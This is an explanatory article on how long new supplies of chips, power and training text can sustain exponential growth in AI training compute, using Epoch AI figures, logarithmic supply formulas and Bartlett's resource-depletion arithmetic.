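# How much time new supplies of chips, power and data buy under exponential training growth

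## How AI training grows and what it uses

Since 2020, AI companies have increased the computing used to train their largest language models about fivefold a year. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that pace, a company that lacks only chips would use up a doubling of its training chips in 5.2 months and a tenfold increase in about 17 months.

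A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers. The model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and predicts each next token. Software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction more accurate. The first stage, called pre-training, repeats this process over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months. In the next stage, post-training, the model practices tasks such as following instructions or solving problems with checkable answers.

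The arithmetic in AI training is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, which equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second at top speed, times the length of the run in seconds, times the fraction of top speed the chips reach in practice.

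Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. An A100 can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips would have done about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed.

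Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The compute stock is the total H100-equivalents of all AI chips in operation. A growth factor is how many times larger a quantity becomes in a year, such as 5x for training compute.

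### Why developers keep enlarging runs

Larger training runs have fairly reliably produced better models for more than a decade. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous ten years to scale. But capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount of capability. OpenAI's early model names followed this pattern, with each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4 taking about a hundred times the compute of the one before. A developer that wants next year's improvement to match last year's has to multiply its compute by the same factor again, so steady progress requires exponentially growing supplies.

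Epoch's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, partly fits that picture. Its frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared in September 2024. Training compute grew exponentially over the same period. But models without reasoning had gained only 6 points a year, and Epoch records no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The straight line therefore reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs, so its slope does not directly measure the return on compute.

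Individual models also depart from the pattern. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large but widely considered disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI divides the growth of training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run grew by 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41x, and the length of the run by 1.53x. On a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply, about 40 percent of the growth came from more chips, 27 percent from faster chips and 33 percent from longer runs. Together the factors give growth of about 3.6x a year, a little under the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly for the same period, because many models lack a known figure for at least one factor. Chips may also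 have run closer to their top speed, by perhaps 1.1x a year, but Epoch left this out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

In a separate dataset from Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019, close to the 2.4x from more chips and faster chips combined. GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020, and xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, could repeat the run in under two hours. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates recent trends to a leading machine in 2030 with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts.

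So training compute outgrew the computers, and developers made up most of the difference by running them for longer.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A long training run commits the developer to the chips and methods available on the day it starts, while a rival that waits can start with better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a simple optimization problem, in which a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline chooses when to start. The compute it gets equals the performance a dollar buys at the start, times the time left until the deadline. Waiting increases the performance per dollar but leaves less time to train.

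Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length. If chips improve by a growth factor *g*ₕ and algorithms by *g*ₛ, it is

*L* = 1 / (ln *g*ₕ + ln *g*ₛ) years.

Under the 2022 estimates, hardware improvements alone would justify training runs of up to 3.6 years. Including better algorithms cut this to 1.2 years. Rising budgets are another reason to wait before starting a run, and including all three factors lowered the optimum to 6.5 months, assuming a developer cannot add chips partway through. Without that assumption, a May 2026 revision put the optimum at 10.2 months.

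Epoch AI updated the inputs in 2025, using 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms. The calculation no longer includes budgets, because engineers can probably add new chips during a run. The formula gives a longest sensible run of 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At that length, starting a month later removes about 12 percent of the training time and makes each remaining hour about 12 percent more productive, so a shorter or longer run would achieve less. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts between 2x and 6x a year, and the 90 percent interval for the longest sensible run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch's newer hardware figure of 1.49x would shorten the central estimate to 8.0 months.

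Training runs for leading language models had grown about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. If that trend continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers do not appear to reason this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch and Harvard students, checked the model against 95 past runs. It found that the runs used chips that were on average two and a half years out of date, and it found no sign that developers were trading length against newer hardware. Researchers who answered the students' questions said that progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. The longest run in the data lasted six months. In a later reply, a member of Epoch agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of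 a late release, but still expected a ceiling of about a year to hold. The formula therefore seems to be a poor account of how companies decide, but a plausible upper bound on how long their runs will last. If fear of a late release is the stronger influence, runs could stop lengthening well short of nine months.

If training runs stopped getting longer, growth would lose a factor of 1.4x and fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. The breakdown since 2018 suggests a larger fall, to the 2.4x a year that came from more and faster chips alone, which is a doubling every nine and a half months. Recent construction favors the higher figure. Since August 2024 the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers could also keep growth at 5x by building faster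 still or by spreading one run over several sites, but they would then need extra hardware and power to replace the growth that came from longer runs.

### Current growth factors

The figures below all come from Epoch AI, most of them from its late 2026 data. The figures for spending at the two companies come from its *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
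| Training compute, leading language models | 5x | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Compute stock | about 3.3x | 7 months | 2022 to 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4x | 6 months | estimate of November 2026 |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3x | 7.6 months | estimate of November 2026 |

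The figure for the compute stock is the most likely to mislead. Epoch AI published it in January 2026 and fitted it to quarterly chip sales, the same kind of data that now yields 2.5x. The older window includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT set off a surge and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Other estimates are lower. Growth in the stock during 2025 is estimated at about 3x, and a year's growth in compute capacity is 2.6x in a November 2026 comparison listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Chips sold in the last two years make up most of the stock, so if sales keep growing at 2.5x, the stock's growth will approach that rate too. Sales growth may even be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches the sales figures.

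Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly. Epoch AI found it nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, after which it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average growth is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch estimates that the cost of training grows by 3.5x a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, almost exactly the yearly growth in training compute. Most of that growth therefore comes from higher spending, and the rest comes from better chips.

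### How a lab can outgrow the world's supply

Training compute can grow 5x a year for a while even if the world's stock of chips grows by 3x or less, because a leading lab starts with only part of that stock and can take a larger part each year. OpenAI is the clearest example because it is the only leading lab that has disclosed its capacity over time. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of the two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The world's stock tripled in 2025. A lab that grows 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x increases its share by a third each year, which can continue only while other users still have a share to lose.

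Money lets a lab do this. Most of the capacity is for rent, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic using fast-growing revenue and investment to sign for more of it. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But competition for chips limits how much computing this money buys. When Epoch AI wrote in May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, so renters did not get the yearly improvement in computing per dollar that the price of new chips would suggest.

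A company can also enlarge its biggest training run faster than its total capacity grows by moving chips from other work. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, and Epoch had estimated that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But the share of chips that must be moved quickly becomes large. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible."

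### How solid the 5x figure is

The evidence for growth up to 2024 is good. Epoch AI measured the trend in several ways that year and got similar answers from most of them. Training compute grew 4.1x a year across all notable models since 2010. After 2018, it grew 4.2x a year among the ten largest models at any time. Among the ten largest language models, it grew 5.0x a year after mid-2020, though the interval for that figure runs from 3.1x to 7.3x. The result depends on which models are included. Adding two game-playing systems with unusually large training runs lowers the post-2018 figure to 3.3x.

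Epoch also tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it predicts 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and the model's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10²⁵.

The evidence on growth after early 2025 is much weaker. The leading companies no longer publish what outsiders would need to estimate it, and Epoch noted in May 2026 that it had limited data beyond that point on closed models, whose developers keep the details private. Epoch has still kept its estimate at 5x a year, most recently in November 2026, and its September summary gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. The same summary lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 works out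 at about 4.3x a year. Another fourteen months at 5x a year would have brought the record to around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no known run comes close to that.

There are also signs that the best models are no longer the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had found more to gain from post-training a smaller model, and lacked the time to do the same on a larger one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times as much. Epoch expected the slowdown to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the budget. An outside guess in a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, puts the pre-training compute of the strongest models of late 2025 at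 10 to 25 times GPT-4's total, or growth of 2.4x to 3.3x a year. This leaves out post-training, which may have been on a similar scale.

Training compute is hard to measure partly because it is unclear what to count. Epoch's figure covers the final training run but omits earlier experiments. If a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small one's total. A company can spend far more on developing a model while the recorded training compute falls, and Epoch thinks this probably happened with GPT-5.

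Because of the secrecy, it is unclear whether companies have done the missing giant runs without announcing them or growth has slowed. OpenAI's seventeenfold expansion in two years shows that it acquired enough chips for much larger runs, but not that it used them that way. The 5x figure is best treated as a measurement up to early 2025 and an assumption since then. The growth rate makes little difference to how long a single doubling of supply lasts, which is 4.6 months at 6x a year, six months at 4x and less than eight at 3x. It matters more over longer periods, since five years of growth multiplies training compute by about 240 at 3x and by more than 3,000 at 5x.

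## How to calculate the time a larger supply buys

One formula lies behind all the doubling times given so far. Suppose that a developer's need for a resource grows by a factor *g* every year, and that the supply is *k* times what the developer needs today. After *t* years the need is *gᵗ* times today's. It catches up with the supply after *T* years, when *gᵀ* = *k*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

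*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

For a doubling of supply and growth of 5x a year, this is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

The formula also covers the more common case, in which a company announces a new supply and readers want to know how much longer a trend can continue. A supply *k* times as large as the old one runs short *T* years after the old one would have. Today's headroom, the ratio of available supply to present need, doesn't affect *T* because it shifts both shortage dates equally.

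| Supply multiplied by | Need grows 5x a year | Need grows 2.5x a year | Need grows 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 17 months | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 13.7 years |

The time bought is proportional to the logarithm of the increase in supply, so a hundredfold increase buys exactly twice as much time as a tenfold one. Errors in estimating the supply matter more when need grows slowly. Overestimating a supply threefold overstates the time bought by eight months if need grows 5x a year, but by more than three years if it grows 1.4x. Errors in the growth factor *g* also matter more when growth is slow. Raising *g* from 1.2 to 1.4 cuts the time bought by a tenfold supply from 12.6 years to 6.8.

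Companies usually announce new supply as an amount, such as 10 gigawatts, but the time it buys depends on the size of the existing supply. If the need for power grows 2.2x a year, adding 10 gigawatts to a supply of 5 gigawatts triples it and buys ln 3 / ln 2.2 = 1.4 years. Adding 10 gigawatts to a supply of 50 increases it by a fifth and buys under three months. Starting from 5 gigawatts, ten additions of 10 gigawatts would buy 3.9 years, more than a third of it from the first. For each addition to buy a full year, the first three would have to be 6, 13 and 29 gigawatts.

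In practice, the formula must also account for how fast use of the particular resource grows, how fast its supply grows, and how long new supply takes to arrive.

### Growth in the need for the resource itself

Training compute grows 5x a year, but the need for most of its inputs grows more slowly. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the need for a resource rises as compute to the power *a*, that need grows by a factor of *gᵃ* each year. Multiplying the supply by *k* then buys ln *k* / (*a* ln *g*) years.

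Text is the standard example. The compute in a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens it reads. A developer that increases both by the same factor needs only ten times the text to use a hundred times the compute. The need for text then grows as the square root of compute, so *a* is one half and all the times in the 5x column double. Doubling the usable text therefore adds 10.3 months instead of 5.2.

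Power has no such exponent, but its growth can be calculated from the growth of compute. A run draws less power if its chips do more operations per unit of energy, or if the developer spreads the work over more weeks. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, therefore divides the growth of compute by the growth of energy efficiency and run length. Compute grew 4.2x a year from 2018. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by 26 percent a year for a broad set of AI chips and 40 percent for the leading ones, and that run length grows by 26 to 50 percent a year. Dividing gives growth in power of between 2.0x and 2.6x a year. Epoch also measured this growth directly, from the hardware used in each run, and found 2.2x a year.

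The same gap between growth in compute and growth in power appears when comparing individual models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, but the data center used to train it drew about seven times as much power, 150 megawatts compared with 22 for GPT-4.

The result changes if compute, run length or efficiency grows at a different rate. EPRI expected that, up to 2030, run length would grow only 10 to 20 percent a year and efficiency would improve 33 to 52 percent a year. If compute still grew 4.2x a year, the need for power would grow 2.3x to 2.9x a year, and at the top of that range a doubling of power would last eight months instead of ten and a half. If compute grew 5x a year, the need for power would grow 2.7x to 3.4x.

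### Growth in the supply

The basic formula treats the new supply as fixed. Most supplies keep growing, and if a supply grows by a factor *s* a year, the need gains on it only by *g*/*s*. The time bought becomes

*T* = ln *k* / ln(*g*/*s*).

Here *k* is the one-off increase in supply, on top of the growth that *s* describes. The effect is large. The table shows how long a tenfold increase lasts when need grows 5x a year.

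| Supply grows per year | Time bought by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| not at all | 1.4 years |
| 2.5x | 3.3 years |
| 3.3x | 5.5 years |
| 4x | 10.3 years |
| 4.5x | 21.9 years |

When *s* reaches *g*, the supply never runs short. When *s* is just below *g*, small changes in either rate change the result a lot, because the formula divides by the logarithm of a number close to one. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year. Across that interval, the time a fixed tenfold supply lasts varies by about five months. If the supply also grows 3.3x a year, it lasts anywhere from 3.9 to 12 years. A forecast that a resource will last another decade may therefore depend only on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates.

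In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2x a year. It thought that leading labs could still enlarge their training runs 5x a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. To make up the difference, the share used by the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 5/2.2 each year, or 2.3 over one year and 5.2 over two. That is possible only if the run starts with no more than about 44 percent of the chips for one year of growth, or 19 percent for two. But Epoch AI based the 2.2x on OpenAI's compute spending, which had risen from around $6 billion to $13 billion in a year, so it left out improvements in how much compute a dollar buys. If OpenAI's computing power instead grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI later estimated, the same increase in training's share would sustain 5x growth for 3.7 to 7.4 years.

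### Lead time

A larger supply buys no time until it arrives. If a company is already using all its supply and its need grows 4x a year, a tenfold supply would cover 20 months of growth. But if the order takes two years to fill, the need will have grown 16-fold by delivery, and the new supply will already be too small.

A lead time of *L* years reduces the time bought from *T* to *T* − *L* years, so an expansion breaks even only if it multiplies supply by *gᴸ*. A lead time of about two years is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. Over two years, a need growing 5x a year grows 25-fold, and one growing 2.2x a year grows 4.8-fold. The largest AI data center known in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That increase would cover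 less than seven months of growth at 5x a year but was more than a year away, so training runs confined to one site would fall behind the trend.

A company that falls behind can still grow. The one in the first example gets a tenfold increase after two years, which averages 3.2x a year. Lead time also causes no shortage if the builder starts early enough. If a company has three times the power it needs and its needs grow 2.2x a year, it will run short in 1.4 years. If it starts a two-year project today, it will be short of power for about seven months. Starting seven months ago would have prevented the shortage, but starting early means committing money before the company needs the power.

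Larger supplies also tend to take longer to obtain. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds around a year to lead times, because the lab moves from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centers and eventually to paying for new chip factories. With growth of 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase buys 2.9 years, and an extra year of waiting would offset about a third of that.

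### Capacity, stocks and fuel

What counts as *k* depends on how training uses the resource.

The formula applies to power without adjustment because power is a capacity. A plant that delivers a gigawatt this year can deliver a gigawatt next year, so the only comparison needed is between the power a run draws and the power available at the time.

Training does not use up text, so next year's model can train on everything this year's did. The calculation therefore compares the largest single dataset with all the text there is. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words in 2024 and projected that it would grow by half by 2030, or about 7 percent a year. If the need for text grows 2.24x a year, doubling the supply adds 10.3 months when the stock is fixed and 11.3 months when it grows at the projected rate. A developer can also train a model on the same text more than once. *Slowdown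 After 2028*, a forum post on the limits to scaling, cites a 2023 result that about five repetitions do little harm. If this increases the usable supply fivefold, it adds two years at the same 2.24x growth rate, but only once, because the next model's supply already includes those repetitions.

Factories add to the stock of chips each year, and chips work for several years, so a change in production affects the stock gradually. Suppose that production has grown 2.5x a year for a long time, that no chips retire, and that production suddenly doubles and then resumes its old growth rate. After one year the stock is 4 times its starting size instead of 2.5 times, which makes it 60 percent larger than it would have been without the doubling. After two years it is 84 percent larger. The stock also responds gradually when production growth slows. If production stopped growing altogether, the stock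 would still grow by 92 percent in the first year, 48 percent in the second and 32 percent in the third.

Fuel disappears as people use it, so the total amount burned has to stay below the reserve, and this needs a different formula. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), derived it by adding up consumption over time. Let *R* be the reserve, *c* the present yearly use, and *r* the continuous growth rate of use, which is ln *g*. Total use up to time *T* is *c*(*eʳᵀ* − 1)/*r*. Setting this equal to *R* gives what Bartlett called the exponential expiration time:

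*T* = (1/*r*) ln(1 + *rR*/*c*).

The ratio *R*/*c* is the number of years the reserve would last at today's rate of use. Energy companies and newspapers usually quote this figure, and Bartlett complained that the same people also called for growth. When he first calculated the expiration time of American coal at one growth rate, he got 44 years, so short a time that he suspected his new calculator and redid the calculation with printed tables of logarithms.

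If the reserve is large compared with yearly use, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and multiplying the reserve by *k* adds almost exactly ln *k* / ln *g* years, as in the basic formula. Bartlett's figures for American oil show how few years a doubling can add. Remaining oil, including Alaska's, would have lasted 31.4 years at the 1970 rate of production, and adding a hypothetical equal amount of shale oil would have doubled that to 62.8 years. With production growing 7 percent a year, the same addition would extend the life of the oil only from 16.6 years to 24.1. As an absurd upper limit, Bartlett calculated that if the whole volume of the Earth were oil, it would last 410 billion years at the 1970 rate of world use, but only 342 years if use kept growing at 7.04 percent a year, as it had since 1890. Bartlett concluded from this that, under exponential growth, nobody needs an accurate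 estimate of a resource's size to say how long it will last.

Bartlett later credited the formula to a 1973 physics article, but it had already appeared in a note to a table in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 Club of Rome report that used a computer model of the world economy to argue that growth would run into physical limits within a century. For each of 19 minerals and fuels, the table gives the number of years that known reserves would last with constant use, with growing use, and with growing use and five times the reserves.

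| Resource | Growth in use per year | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 years | 111 years | 150 years |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 years | 95 years | 154 years |
| Aluminum | 6.4% | 100 years | 31 years | 55 years |
| Natural gas | 4.7% | 38 years | 22 years | 49 years |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 years | 21 years | 48 years |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 years | 20 years | 50 years |
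| Gold | 4.1% | 11 years | 9 years | 29 years |

The formula reproduces all of these figures and most of the others in the original table, but it gives 65 years for cobalt, where the table has 60, and 11 for mercury, where the table has 13. A fivefold reserve adds proportionally less time for the resources that look most abundant. It adds about a third to the life of coal but triples that of gold, because gold would run out before consumption had grown much.

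The time a supply buys also depends on whether it can be reused. The Club of Rome report calculates that if industry recycled all its chromium, demand would not exceed supply for 235 years, compared with 95 years without recycling. With perfect recycling, chromium is reused instead of used up, so the basic formula applies. With *k* = 420 and *g* = 1.026, it gives 235 years.

Cash and the natural gas that feeds a data center's generators are fuels in this sense, but most inputs to AI training are not. If the cost of training grows 3.5x a year, a fund that would cover ten years of training at today's cost would last about two years and one month.

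### Prices, substitutes and new discoveries

If the years in the last column of the table are counted from 1970, gold should have run out in 1999, natural gas in 2019 and petroleum in 2020. The world still produces all three in large quantities. Economists objected from the start that the calculation leaves out how markets respond to scarcity, and on this evidence they were right about the minerals.

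Solow (1973), in *Is the end of the world at hand?*, called the lack of any functioning price system the most glaring defect of such models. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it or switch to something else, which lowers *g*. Producers open poorer deposits, look for new ones and improve their methods, which raises *k*. The oil shocks of the 1970s are the usual example of a change in demand. According to the textbook section *Natural Resources and Growth, Revisited*, American oil use grew at about the same rate as the economy before 1973. When prices jumped, drivers switched to smaller cars and industry worked to cut its energy bills.

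Reserves are not fixed either, because companies revise them whenever prices, exploration methods or even definitions change, as *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems (2014)* points out in its review of fossil fuel forecasts. The growth rates in the 1972 table also did not allow for any response. They came from 1970 projections by the US Bureau of Mines, which the research institute Resources for the Future described as assuming no significant change in technology, tastes or relative prices. Mercure and Salas found the same weakness in energy models four decades later, reporting in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources (2012)* that rigid assumptions about demand or prices produce unrealistic depletion times. When they let investors choose between technologies, substitution held prices down and kept individual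 resources from running out.

Bartlett and the Club of Rome's team knew that the simple calculation was not a forecast. Bartlett wrote that the expiration times "are not predictions of the future" and expected production of a fuel to rise and fall in a bell-shaped curve. The Club of Rome's team also ran a second model of chromium that included prices, mining technology and substitution. In that model, use of chromium grew, slowed as its price rose, and ended after 125 years, compared with 95 in the simple calculation. Doubling the reserves added only 20 years. A larger supply therefore still added little time once prices were included, at least in a model where the team also chose how fast technology could improve and how easily other metals could replace chromium.

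The calculation depends mainly on how easily one input can replace another. Nordhaus (1992) analyzed this in *Lethal Model 2*, a review of the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, using a standard model of economic growth in which output depends on labor, capital, land and natural resources. He put the share of natural resources at about a tenth, so losing 1 percent of them reduces output by about 0.1 percent. Whether that share stays small depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below one and technology raises the productivity of all inputs equally, the share of the slowest-growing input keeps rising until output grows hardly any faster than that input, apart from what better technology adds. If the elasticity is above one, the scarce input matters less and less. Technology that specifically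 saves the scarce input can have the same effect even when the elasticity is below one. Nordhaus thought natural resources were unlikely to hold back growth, but added that earlier false alarms did not prove there was no danger.

AI researchers now have the same argument about compute and algorithms. Better algorithms substitute for chips because they let a developer get the same model from less compute. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. If the two are poor substitutes, a shortage of chips slows AI progress overall, which is an objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, concludes that there is a good chance compute would not be the bottleneck. Forethought calls the piece a rough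 research note, and the elasticity for AI research remains in dispute.

Need may not go on growing, but that objection doesn't change the arithmetic. If need grows by *g* and supply is *k* times as large, the supply lasts *T* years. An economist who had read Bartlett's paper told him "It is all wrong" but only repeated this when asked for specific errors, and the derivation contains none. *T* is therefore best read as a deadline for finding more supply, finding a substitute or accepting slower growth. The effects will usually appear sooner, since prices rise well before a resource is gone. In AI, the price of renting chips was already climbing in early 2026.

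The formula also gives a deadline for finding substitutes or more supply. Both take time, so the deadline matters more for AI, where demand grows much faster, than it did for metals. At the rate in the 1972 table, copper use would have taken 36 years to grow fivefold, while training compute has grown that much every year. Markets had decades to replace copper and oil, and they needed that long. Bartlett noted that nuclear power supplied 1.3 percent of American energy 31 years after the first reactor ran in December 1942. A lab can adopt a better algorithm within months, so some substitution in AI can keep up with growth of 5x a year, but companies cannot add power plants and chip factories nearly as quickly, whatever the price.

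### Common errors

The most damaging error is to use the growth rate of one resource for another. Training compute has grown 5x a year, while the need for power has grown 2.2x. A forecaster who applies the compute rate to power will conclude that a doubling of supply lasts five months, when it lasts ten and a half. The supply and the growth rate must also cover the same users. EPRI estimated that all US AI data centers had a capacity of 5 gigawatts in 2025 and could pass 50 by 2030, which is growth of about 1.6x a year. At that rate, a doubling lasts 18 months. New power for the whole country should be compared with this rate, not with the growth of a single company's largest training run.

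A related mistake is to treat growth factors as percentages. Growth of 5x a year is an increase of 400 percent. Bartlett's formula, and the rule that divides 70 by the percentage to get a doubling time, work well for oil because at 5 percent a year the percentage is close to the logarithm of the growth factor. At 5x a year, the percentage is much larger than the logarithm, so dividing 70 by 400 gives a doubling time of two months when the true figure is more than five. The correct value of *r* in Bartlett's formula is then ln 5 = 1.61, not 4.

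Announcements also make it easy to confuse FLOP, which measure the total computation in a training run, with gigawatts, which measure the rate at which a data center draws energy. Converting one to the other requires the length of the run, the efficiency of the chips and the fraction of their top speed they reach. OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, would draw 1.2 gigawatts, eight times as much as the 150-megawatt cluster that trained Grok 3. At 2.2x yearly growth in power, an eightfold increase covers 2.6 years. Using the 5x yearly growth in compute instead mixes the two measures and gives 15 months.

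It is also easy to count the same gain twice. The figure of 2.2x for yearly growth in power already accounts for better chips and longer runs. Dividing it by 1.4 because chips become 40 percent more efficient each year would wrongly reduce growth to 1.6x, and increase the time bought by doubling the power supply from ten and a half months to eighteen. Adjusting chip sales in H100-equivalents for efficiency can cause the same error, because a faster chip already counts as more than one. The formula for a growing supply also double-counts a new factory if it is included in both the one-off increase *k* and the yearly growth *s*.

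Progress can continue after a trend ends. When headroom runs out for a capacity or a stock, growth falls to the rate at which supply is growing. If chips were the limit and the stock grew 2.5x a year, training compute would still increase tenfold every 30 months, compared with every 17 months at 5x. Even if one input stops growing, others can sometimes make up for it. American coal production rose 6.69 percent a year from 1860 to 1910 and then stayed roughly level for 60 years. Bartlett calculated that if the growth had continued, the country would have used up the lower estimate of its coal by about 1967. Energy use kept growing after coal production leveled off because oil and gas supplied the increase. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, examined a possible slowdown in compute and judged that more efficient hardware and algorithms could keep AI progressing, though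 probably without making up the whole loss. Its example was AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that made its advance without record amounts of compute.

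## How much time new data buys

A larger model needs more text to train on, so the stock of text limits how large a training run can usefully be. The standard rule for matching the two comes from Chinchilla, a model that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2022. Its developers trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

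*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ*.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because language is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run needs *C* = 6*ND*. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can enlarge the model only by giving it less text. DeepMind found that the loss was lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If *r* stands for this ratio, a dataset of *D* tokens suits a model with *D*/*r* parameters, and the largest run it supports is

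*C* = 6 × (*D*/*r*) × *D* = 6*D*²/*r*.

Because the formula squares *D*, ten times the data supports a hundred times the compute, which is 2.9 years of growth at 5x a year.

### When the web runs out

Epoch AI applied this rule in 2024. The largest known datasets then held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) held about 500 trillion without duplicates, roughly 30 times as much. A developer could use that text to train a model with 30 times the parameters, using 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 4x a year, as Epoch assumed, the text would last ln 900 / ln 4 = 4.9 years, until about 2029. At 5x a year, it would last 4.2 years.

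The figure for the web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The paper multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page, and counts one token for every 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, but at 5x growth the difference changes when the data runs out by only three and a half years.

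Villalobos and colleagues also found that training datasets grew 2.4x a year across about 80 language models since 2010, close to the 2.24x given by the square root of 5. They combined this trend with a forecast of compute and concluded that training datasets will match the usable stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. Their median estimate is 2028, when the largest runs would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

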